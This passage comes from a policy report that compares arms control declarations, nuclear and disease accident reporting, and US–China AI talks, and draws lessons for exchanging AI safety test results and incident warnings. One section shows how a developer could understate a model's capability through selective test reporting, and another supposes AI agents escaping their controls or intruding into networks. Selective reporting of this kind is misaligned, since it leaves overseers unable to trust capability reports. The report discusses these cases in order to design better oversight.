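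Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, but Western officials have continued to doubt this, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", but add that it may be better than people fear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Russia's later returns do little to settle the matter, because readers cannot see inside the laboratories and so will believe the returns only if they trust Russia.

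The United States also lied about biological weapons. President Nixon sincerely renounced them in November 1969, but the FBI and the US Army, which had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, kept telling Moscow that a secret American programme continued. They undermined a true statement by their own government until the White House found out in 1971 and stopped them. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect Moscow's decision to break the treaty. He and Zilinskas were less certain in their book, where they suggested that it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

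### The sites India and Pakistan agreed not to attack

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every New Year's Day since 1992, under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. Each government hands its list to the other's diplomats, in Islamabad and New Delhi at the same time (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026).

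On 1 January 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th year in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) from News On AIR, India's public radio. They did so although relations had been "under deep freeze" since the fighting of May 2025, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). The exchanges also continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the crisis after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Preparing a list takes little work, and neither government has to meet the other or concede anything in public.

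Nobody inspects the sites, and each country reportedly left a uranium enrichment plant off its first list. The governments do not publish the lists, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are now. But these omissions matter less than omissions from a biological return, because the purpose of the lists is to record which places the two sides have promised not to bomb.

This gives each government a reason to be honest about the sites its rival has already found. Suppose Pakistan is deciding whether to list a plant and thinks there is a probability *k* that India knows about it. If India does know, listing the plant protects it, which is worth *V* to Pakistan. If India does not know, listing it gives away a secret, at a cost of *C*. Pakistan gains from listing the plant if

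*kV* > (1 − *k*)*C*.

If the secret is worth three times as much as the protection, Pakistan will list the plant only when it thinks India is more than 75% likely to know about it already. The lists will therefore contain mostly facilities that the other country already knows about.

The list can be useful even when it contains nothing new. Before the exchange, India might have known about a reactor, but Pakistan could not be sure that India knew what it was. Afterwards, an Indian commander cannot bomb the reactor and claim that he mistook it for a fertiliser factory. Indian planners also get an official list of sites not to target. The list gives no protection against a government that decides to break its promise not to attack. Nor does the absence of an attack prove that the promise worked, since both sides have had other good reasons not to spread radioactive material near the border.

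### New START without inspections

New START, which came into force in 2011, had much better checks than either of these arrangements, but later lost them. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. According to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, the two governments exchanged data about these forces, notified each other of changes, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year.

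The declarations and the inspections depended on each other. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If a government had secretly added warheads to a tenth of its missiles, one random check would have had a 10% chance of detecting it, and ten checks a 65% chance. Without the declarations, inspectors could still have counted the warheads on one missile, but they would have had nothing to compare the count with.

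The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia refused to resume them or to attend the treaty's consultations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped exchanging data too. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. Both governments continued to say they were keeping to the treaty's numerical limits.

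American officials could no longer give a total for Russia's forces. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) called the missing notices "a principal means" of learning which weapons Russia had eliminated or converted. It also said the United States could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty.

However, the State Department still had "high confidence" in January 2025 that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The department also thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it for part of the year.

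The difference comes from what satellites can see. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judges that both sides can probably still check the limits on missiles, launchers and bombers from a distance. Warheads are harder to count because several can sit under one missile's nose cone. Washington therefore had good reason to believe Russia's promise about launchers, but much less reason to believe its promise about warheads. Its confidence about warheads probably also came partly from years of inspections, which had shown how Russia usually loaded its missiles. That knowledge becomes less reliable as Russia introduces new missiles.

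New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. A State Department official who was asked whether the two sides had a "gentlemen's agreement" said he knew of none, Antiwar.com reported in *State Department Official*. The US administration wants a different treaty. Its under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, complained that New START had left out shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

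Lavrov's statement is therefore a conditional, unverified declaration, and the Americans have made no matching promise. It may still restrain Russia a little, because building far above the old limits would visibly contradict it. Adding a few dozen warheads to existing missiles would be much harder to prove.

### The charge of false assurance

Critics of unchecked declarations argue that they are worse than nothing, because an honest state relaxes while a dishonest one does as it likes. Some Republicans in Congress took this view of New START in its last weeks. Mast (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in a January letter to the secretary of state that Russia had exploited the treaty while it constrained the United States. The argument is stronger against a treaty with limits than against a yearly declaration, because a state that files a biological return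 does not give up any weapons it was allowed to have.

An unverified declaration could still do harm if its readers believed it too readily. A careful reader would learn little from a clean declaration, since states that cheat file them too. But a busy minister might be reassured by a thick folder of forms and cut the budget for disease surveillance. In the best-documented cases, governments were not so easily reassured. London and Washington did not let Soviet denials outweigh Pasechnik's evidence, and the State Department refused to certify Russia once the data stopped.

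Another worry is that governments will treat the forms as a reason not to agree on inspections. Some members of the convention see voluntary measures as a distraction from formal verification, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a daily report on the talks in Geneva. Their view has some support in the convention's history, since negotiations on a binding protocol stopped in 2001 and the forms are still in use. But the forms have not ended the demand for checks. In February 2026 there was clear consensus that a new group on compliance and verification should follow the convention's 2027 review conference, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

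Defenders of these "confidence-building" returns make a modest case, that filling in the forms helps a government even if no foreigner reads them. The government has to find out which of the country's laboratories handle dangerous germs, and ministries that rarely speak to each other have to share what they know. In the August 2025 debate, Bhutan said that small states mostly lacked the resources to file, rather than the will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

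Defenders also say that a series of returns can expose contradictions. If a state lists a high-security laboratory for ten years and then drops it, somebody can ask what happened to it, though at present hardly anybody does. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis had limited the value of the returns. In the secretariat's poll, 77% of officials thought it would be useful to discuss the returns together.

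The convention's annual meeting would be an obvious place to discuss this, but it needs consensus even to adopt its rules. Russia has objected to the proposed role of observers, so the meetings since 2022 have done little more than set dates, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) explains. The December 2025 meeting had three days available but finished on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

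The returns are probably worth the few weeks of work they take, mainly because of what governments learn about themselves. They are poor evidence that a country under suspicion has nothing to hide. Making them compulsory, as several delegations want, would produce more returns but would not make a hidden laboratory easier to find.

### Exchanging AI test results

The biological forms include no question about AI models that can design viruses. The chairman of the convention's working group raised recent reports of such designs at its August 2026 meeting, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Governments or developers could instead exchange safety test results and lists of dangerous capabilities they have found, such as the ability to break into networks or help someone make a pathogen. Such an exchange would share the main weakness of the biological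 returns, because a sender could mislead readers without writing anything untrue.

Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of hacking tasks on average. Its developer runs a 20-task test ten times and reports only the worst result, which by chance alone will typically be about three successes, or 15%. Anyone who saw the logs of that run would confirm the figure, but it makes the model look half as capable as it is. The developer could also test without the software tools that make the model more effective, or report on the model it sells rather than a stronger one it uses internally.

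A better form would make these omissions harder. For every model above an agreed size, released or not, the sender would have to answer "tested and found", "tested and not found" or "not tested" for each capability on a fixed list, and state how many times it ran each test and with what tools. A developer that wanted to hide a result would have to write something false, which is riskier if an employee or a leaked document later contradicts it. It could still answer "not tested", which, as in the disclosure models described earlier, looks suspicious only if the reader has reason to think the developer ran the test.

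The entries should also be specific enough to check later. "Our models are safe" is too vague. If the developer names the model version, the test and the score, other laboratories can repeat the test when the model goes on sale. They would have to allow for safeguards added before release, which can make the public version look weaker than the one the developer tested. Outsiders cannot check models that never leave the company unless it lets them in, just as inspectors cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone without access.

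A developer also needs some reason to report a dangerous capability when its rivals might not. India and Pakistan have one, because the sites they list are protected. In an AI exchange, a developer that reports a way of getting past its model's safeguards might receive the fixes that other developers have found for the same problem. This would work best for weaknesses that many models share, and badly for a capability that only one developer has, because the others would have no fix to offer and might try to copy the capability.

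Finally, somebody has to read the reports. If five developers each sent results for four models a year, the exchange would produce only 20 reports annually, and a small technical staff could compare each one with the last and send questions back. The staff should not need every participant's consent to do this, because a single reluctant member could otherwise block the questions, as Russia has done in Geneva.

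## Do states report their own accidents?

Governments usually admit an accident once foreigners can detect it and trace its source, but seldom before. Accident reports are the closest precedent for the messages an AI incident channel would carry, because the sender has to admit that it lost control of something dangerous. Washington and Moscow have been required to report nuclear weapons accidents to each other since 1971. Treaties with more members have required reports of reactor accidents since 1986 and of new disease outbreaks since 2007.

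### The 1971 duty to report nuclear incidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Five years later they sped up these reports with a secret protocol, attached to the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, that assigned a short code to each of six emergencies. Both sides held the full text that each code stood for, so an operator only had to send a word and a number over the hotline.

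| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please explain |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning systems; please explain |
| ATOM 444 | A missile of ours without a nuclear weapon has gone wrong and may leave our territory |
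| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident; please explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we do not want you to misread our actions |

When a state uses one of the three codes for requesting an explanation, the receiver must urgently send what it knows. The original hotline agreement did not include this duty. The Pentagon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval.

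The protocol took effect in March 1977 and appears to have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). No public record shows that either government sent one of the codes.

The Soviet Union had at least two accidents in the late 1970s that it could have reported under the 1971 agreement. In September 1977, Podvig recounts, a crew on the Kamchatka peninsula damaged a nuclear-armed missile while loading it into a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran training data through a live computer during a party official's visit. Command centres up to the General Staff received a false alarm of a missile attack from China, which one of them cancelled about seven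 minutes before the projected impact. Moscow could have argued that neither event met the agreement's criteria for reporting, since the warhead did not detonate and the false alarm concerned Chinese missiles.

The Americans had their own false alarm on 9 November 1979, when test software simulating a Soviet attack fed into the live displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but he was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Soviet leaders surely read about the alarm in the American press. Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied 25 days after the alarm, calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

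NATO members were then debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and State Department officials worried that the allies would become nervous if Washington seemed too casual about the alarm. The department briefed the allies before replying to Moscow because it feared that Soviet diplomats would use the episode to cast doubt on America's control of its weapons.

Washington could also have said that it owed Moscow no report, because its warning systems had not detected any objects. The 1971 duty to report is weak because the government that had the accident decides whether it "could create a risk" of war. Once American officers knew the alarm was false, they no longer saw much risk, but a Soviet officer who had watched the planes take off would not have known it was false.

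### Chernobyl by the clock

The Soviet Union had no treaty duty to report a reactor accident in April 1986. The times below are Moscow time.

- **Saturday 26 April, 1:23 a.m.** Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine explodes.
- **Sunday 27 April, 2 p.m.** Buses begin to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. The government still says nothing abroad.
- **Monday 28 April, about 9 a.m.** A radiation alarm goes off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, when a worker walks past a detector. Engineers first suspect their own reactor.
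- **Later on Monday.** Swedish experts work out from the wind and the mix of radioactive substances that the cloud came from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials tell Swedish diplomats that they know of no accident.
- **Monday, 9 p.m.** A Soviet television newsreader announces in a few sentences that an accident has damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

The announcement came nearly 68 hours after the explosion but only about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. Instruments in Finland and Poland had also detected the cloud, but Sweden was the first to make it public. It is hard to believe that Moscow would have announced the accident that evening if Sweden had not asked about it.

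Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the country about the Chernobyl accident until 14 May 1986. In August Soviet scientists gave experts in Vienna an unusually frank report, hundreds of pages long, but it still put most of the blame on the operators and said too little about faults in the reactor's design. International advisers revised their own view of the causes in 1992. A government can therefore admit an accident and report on it at length while still leaving out an important part.

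### What the 1986 convention requires

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of Chernobyl. It took effect on 27 October 1986, according to a 1986 circular of the same name from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must then send details of the probable cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather, its own measurements and any steps it has taken to protect people. Each member must also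 keep a contact point available around the clock.

Much of this depends on the reporting state's judgement. The convention does not specify how much radiation counts as significant or how many hours "forthwith" allows. The state sends the data "as then available" to it, so a government that has not looked for the cause need not give one. The IAEA passes on what it receives, but the convention gives it no right to inspect the site or demand an explanation from a state that stays silent. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out when it joined.

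The duty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on warships. It does not cover nuclear weapons, but states may report accidents with them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will.

Within a week of signing, the Soviet Union had an accident on a submarine carrying two reactors and about 30 nuclear warheads. On 3 October 1986 an explosion tore open a missile tube on the K-219, north of Bermuda, killing three of the crew. Moscow told Washington the same day. Gorbachev's message reached President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. In it, Gorbachev assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or contamination. An American admiral reached much the same view about the dangers of a nuclear explosion and contamination.

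The submarine sank three days later. Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had thanked him for the quick information, and he proposed reporting the sinking in the same way (National Security Archive, 2016, in English).

Chernobyl had taught the Soviet leaders how much harm secrecy could do them, but K-219 was also an easy accident to disclose. The submarine was in trouble off the American coast, where the US Navy was almost certain to notice it, and Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week. The head of the Soviet navy told the Politburo that the design was outdated, so it hardly mattered if the Americans salvaged parts of it.

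### Ruthenium-106 and Nyonoksa

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found traces in the air of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that reactors produce. The IAEA asked governments what they knew, and none reported an accident that could explain it. In November, France's radiation safety institute estimated that the ruthenium had been released between the Volga and the Urals in late September. Russia's weather service then published readings from Argayash, in the southern Urals, that were nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. The nearby Mayak plant, which reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, denied that it was the source. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no satellite carrying ruthenium that had come down.

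In 2019 a large group of scientists concluded from more than a thousand measurements that the cloud had most probably come from Mayak. Russia has never accepted this. A waste tank exploded at the plant in 1957, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

Even if the scientists are right, Russia may not have broken the convention. The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russian officials could say the release was not "of radiological safety significance" abroad. But they would have had to make that judgement in the first hours, when nobody could be sure how far the cloud would spread.

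On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people. Russia's defence ministry said the same day that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that nothing harmful had escaped. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. On 10 August Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that five of its employees had died while working on an "isotope power source". That October the American diplomat Thomas DiNanno said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

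The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has stations in Russia that sample the air for radioactive particles. Two of them, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more stopped on 13 August. Operators blamed technical problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was a fair point because the test ban treaty is not in force. Still, the gaps were some evidence that Russia was withholding data. If each station is out of action on one day in fifty, independently of the others, two particular stations will both be out on the same day about once in 2,500 days. A shared network fault would make this more likely, but Russia did not adequately explain why four stations failed within days of a nuclear accident.

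National sensors are a poor check on a government that can switch them off. Norway found traces of radioactive iodine on its side of the border that August, using instruments the Russian government could not switch off.

### SARS, COVID-19 and the 24-hour rule

Until 2007 the international health rules required governments to report only a few old diseases, such as cholera and plague. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, one day after the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange epidemic in Guangdong. Officials then understated the number of patients in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's patient count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the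 city's mayor.

The International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007, changed the duty. A government now asks four questions about an outbreak or other health event:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

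If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours. It must report SARS and a few other diseases whatever the answers. The fourth question is clever because the risk of trade restrictions, which tempts a government to keep quiet, also counts towards the duty to report.

But the 24 hours start only once the government has assessed the event, so officials who do not want to report can delay the assessment. The rules partly make up for this by letting the WHO use other sources, such as doctors and news reports, and ask the government to confirm what they say. The government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may share its information with other countries. No nuclear agreement gives the IAEA quite the same powers after an accident.

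The hardest test of the rules was the outbreak in Wuhan. On 27 December 2019 a hospital there reported patients with an unexplained pneumonia to local health officials. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice, which leaked online within hours. The next day the commission published a statement about 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China found on the commission's website. The WHO asked the government for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, about a day late, that put the number of cases at 44.

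This was fast by the standards of 2003, but Chinese officials were then slow to say how easily the virus spread, which was the worse failure. Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues, and the city's official case count stayed at 41 from 11 to 15 January. A Chinese laboratory published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission. The government did not confirm that people were infecting each other until 20 January. The local authorities may also have kept some of this from Beijing, as happens when officials who must report a problem to their superiors fear being blamed for it.

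Amended rules took effect in most countries in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and direct governments to pay particular attention to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. The 24-hour rule stays the same, and the WHO still needs a government's consent to send investigators, so an official can delay an assessment about as easily as in 2019.

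Honest governments also have reason to hesitate to report an accident. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government reported it at once. Within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A health minister elsewhere could have concluded that it is better to let another country report first.

### The missile that India fired by accident

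At 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence centre detected a fast-moving object near Sirsa, in northern India. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. The object was an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile and killed nobody.

India said nothing that night. Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight at a press conference the next evening and demanded an explanation. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry announced that a "technical malfunction" during maintenance had caused an accidental firing, and called it deeply regrettable. An inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them in August. India declined Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

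The two countries' military operations chiefs had a working telephone line, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan. The 2005 agreement on missile tests does not cover cruise missiles. A 2007 agreement requires each country to report accidents involving nuclear weapons immediately, but this missile was unarmed, so India could say the agreement did not apply. Washington and Moscow had written ATOM 444 for almost exactly this kind of event. Even a warning sent as fast as theirs would have arrived at about the same time as the missile, but it would still have been useful during the following hour, when Pakistani officers had to decide whether more missiles were coming.

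Pakistan reportedly prepared to fire a similar missile in return, then held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. An attack would probably have looked different. Pakistan's radar had detected one missile, which carried no explosives and hit nothing of value, and the ceasefire in Kashmir had mostly held for a year. India's admission came too late to influence the decision, but it gave Pakistan's government an official explanation to offer its public, which made it easier to keep holding back.

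### Does outside detection make states report?

The table compares seven of these cases.

| Case | Delay before admission | Who outside the government noticed first | Did the state confirm it? | Cost of admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 68 hours | Foreign monitoring stations, after about two days | Yes, but with an incomplete account of the cause | High: blame at home and doubts about Soviet reactors |
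| K-219, 1986 | Same day | No known detection before Moscow's message | Yes | Low: an outdated submarine |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Three months | Local doctors, then the WHO through an email | Yes, with false figures for Beijing until April | High: lost trade and tourism |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | No admission | European laboratories, within about a week | No | Moderate: damage to a state company |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Same day for the explosion, two days for its radioactive part | Sensors in Severodvinsk | Partly | High: a secret weapon |
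| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Four days from the first hospital report | Local doctors, then readers of a leaked notice | Yes, but late about how it spread | Very high: closed borders and blame |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Two days | Pakistani radar, at once | Yes, but with a wrong first explanation | Moderate: embarrassment and three officers' careers |

In four cases (Chernobyl, K-219, Nyonoksa and the BrahMos), foreign governments could have identified the country responsible within three days using their own instruments or forces. In all four, the responsible government admitted at least the basic event in that time. In the other three cases, foreigners could not have identified the country that quickly, and no government admitted the event within three days. This fits the theory that governments are less likely to lie when they are likely to be exposed. The damage an admission would do explains less,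 because Moscow admitted Chernobyl within three days even though doing so was damaging, while the ruthenium leak would have been less damaging to admit but was not admitted as quickly.

If detection made no difference, a split this neat would occur by chance one time in 35. That figure depends on counting reports as prompt only if they came within three days, which is an arbitrary limit. With a limit of four days, COVID-19 would also count as prompt, and the result would occur by chance one time in seven. Explosions are also easier to recognise than new diseases, so states might have reported the health cases more slowly even if foreign sensors had been perfect.

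The selection of cases is a bigger problem. An accident that nobody noticed and no government admitted cannot appear in the table. There may be many such accidents. The Soviet false alarms of the 1970s, for example, became known many years later through memoirs and semi-official histories. This suggests that states rarely report what only they can see. South Africa's report on Omicron is an exception, although a new variant is not a government's fault in the way an accident is.

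Detection by outsiders seems to have a clearer effect on when a government speaks than on how much it says. The Soviet Union confirmed Chernobyl about 12 hours after the alarm in Sweden, China reported SARS a day after the email reached the WHO, and Wuhan published its first statement a day after the leak. Each government had known about the event well before outsiders did, and its statements were often incomplete or wrong, particularly about the cause.

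Some AI incidents will be easier for others to trace than others. An agent that breaks into a foreign hospital is a little like the BrahMos, because the victim can see the intrusion. But if the agent works through rented servers in a third country, the victim may have to infer where it came from, much as the European laboratories did in 2017. If an agent escapes its controls without leaving its developer's network, foreigners may learn of it only from a leak. Companies that train AI models are as tempted as governments to wait before reporting an accident.

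A duty to report such incidents would work better if the deadline ran from when someone first noticed the event, because a deadline that runs from a formal assessment gives states a reason to assess slowly. The first message could be as short as an ATOM code, stating that an AI agent has escaped and which networks it may reach, and the cause can follow later. India's first explanation came after two days and was still wrong, and Pakistan had needed to know much sooner whether a second missile was coming.

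## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or published any rules for it. The earlier agreements were statements of principle and did not oblige anyone to send a warning.

### From The Hague to Beijing

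In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty countries have endorsed it. They say they will test their military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and requires no reports or inspections, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country is doing what it promised. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that countries endorsed that November left this out.

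Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that experts should discuss AI risks, and US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper from the summer of 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It demanded little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine, and neither could inspect the other's command system.

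The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. The paper attributes this mainly to staffing. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, so the talks were run by generalists who did not test AI models or have authority over them. That may be part of the explanation, though a new president could have dropped well-staffed talks too.

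Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, instead described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The US government published no equivalent statement.

### What the two governments signed up to in September

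On 20 September 2026, after a weekend of talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

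The White House published the results of Xi's visit to Washington late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both. The American text says the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text says they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

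The American and Chinese texts differ by one word on the incident channel. Both say that the two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel", but it is for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Neither government seems to have published anything else about the channel's terms.

Trump decided that "super intelligence" (SI) was a better name for AI and wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using "AI". The difference in terms is mostly harmless, but a duty officer in Beijing who receives a warning of an "SI incident" will need to know that it may concern an ordinary AI agent rather than a machine more intelligent than any human.

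The presidents also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump said of superintelligence that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel suits both positions because it does not require anyone to slow down or change a product.

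### Did the November dialogue happen?

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also described the channel as a direct one for "serious" incidents, a word the September texts do not use. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was operating.

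Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described the outcome that way, so the report needs confirmation.

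The two presidents talked about AI in November, so in a loose sense that month's exchange took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might simply mean their meeting. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of technical officials or an exchange of the testing methods that Bessent mentioned.

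On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's wording left room for dispute. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's defences that shoot down an incoming missile automatically would break the first rule but probably not the second. Xinhua's sentence about human control does not mention armed forces. Even with agreed wording, a rival could hardly tell from outside whether an officer had considered a strike or just pressed a button when prompted by the software.

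Military contacts have been easier to follow. Officials from the Chinese and American defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers reviewed encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December. In December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time, at the G20 summit in Florida.

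The AI channel has gone ten weeks without an announcement, but this does not prove that it has failed. The Moscow–Washington hotline had a simpler purpose and still took more than eight months to go from an American proposal to a working line.

### What nobody has defined in public

Five matters remain open:

- Which incidents call for a warning? Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash.
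- Who answers? Neither government has named an office, or said whether the person on duty will understand AI.
- How quickly must a warning go out? The health regulations allow 24 hours after an assessment. No deadline is public for AI.
- What must the receiver do? Washington and Moscow owed each other urgent replies to certain nuclear messages. The September texts do not even promise an acknowledgement.
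- How could the receiver check a warning? The texts provide no inspection, no exchange of logs and no right to ask questions.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

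The two governments may have settled some of this in private, as Washington and Moscow did with their ATOM codes. An AI channel is different because companies will usually be the first to learn of an incident, and they cannot tell their government in time if they do not know what counts as one.

### Designs for the channel

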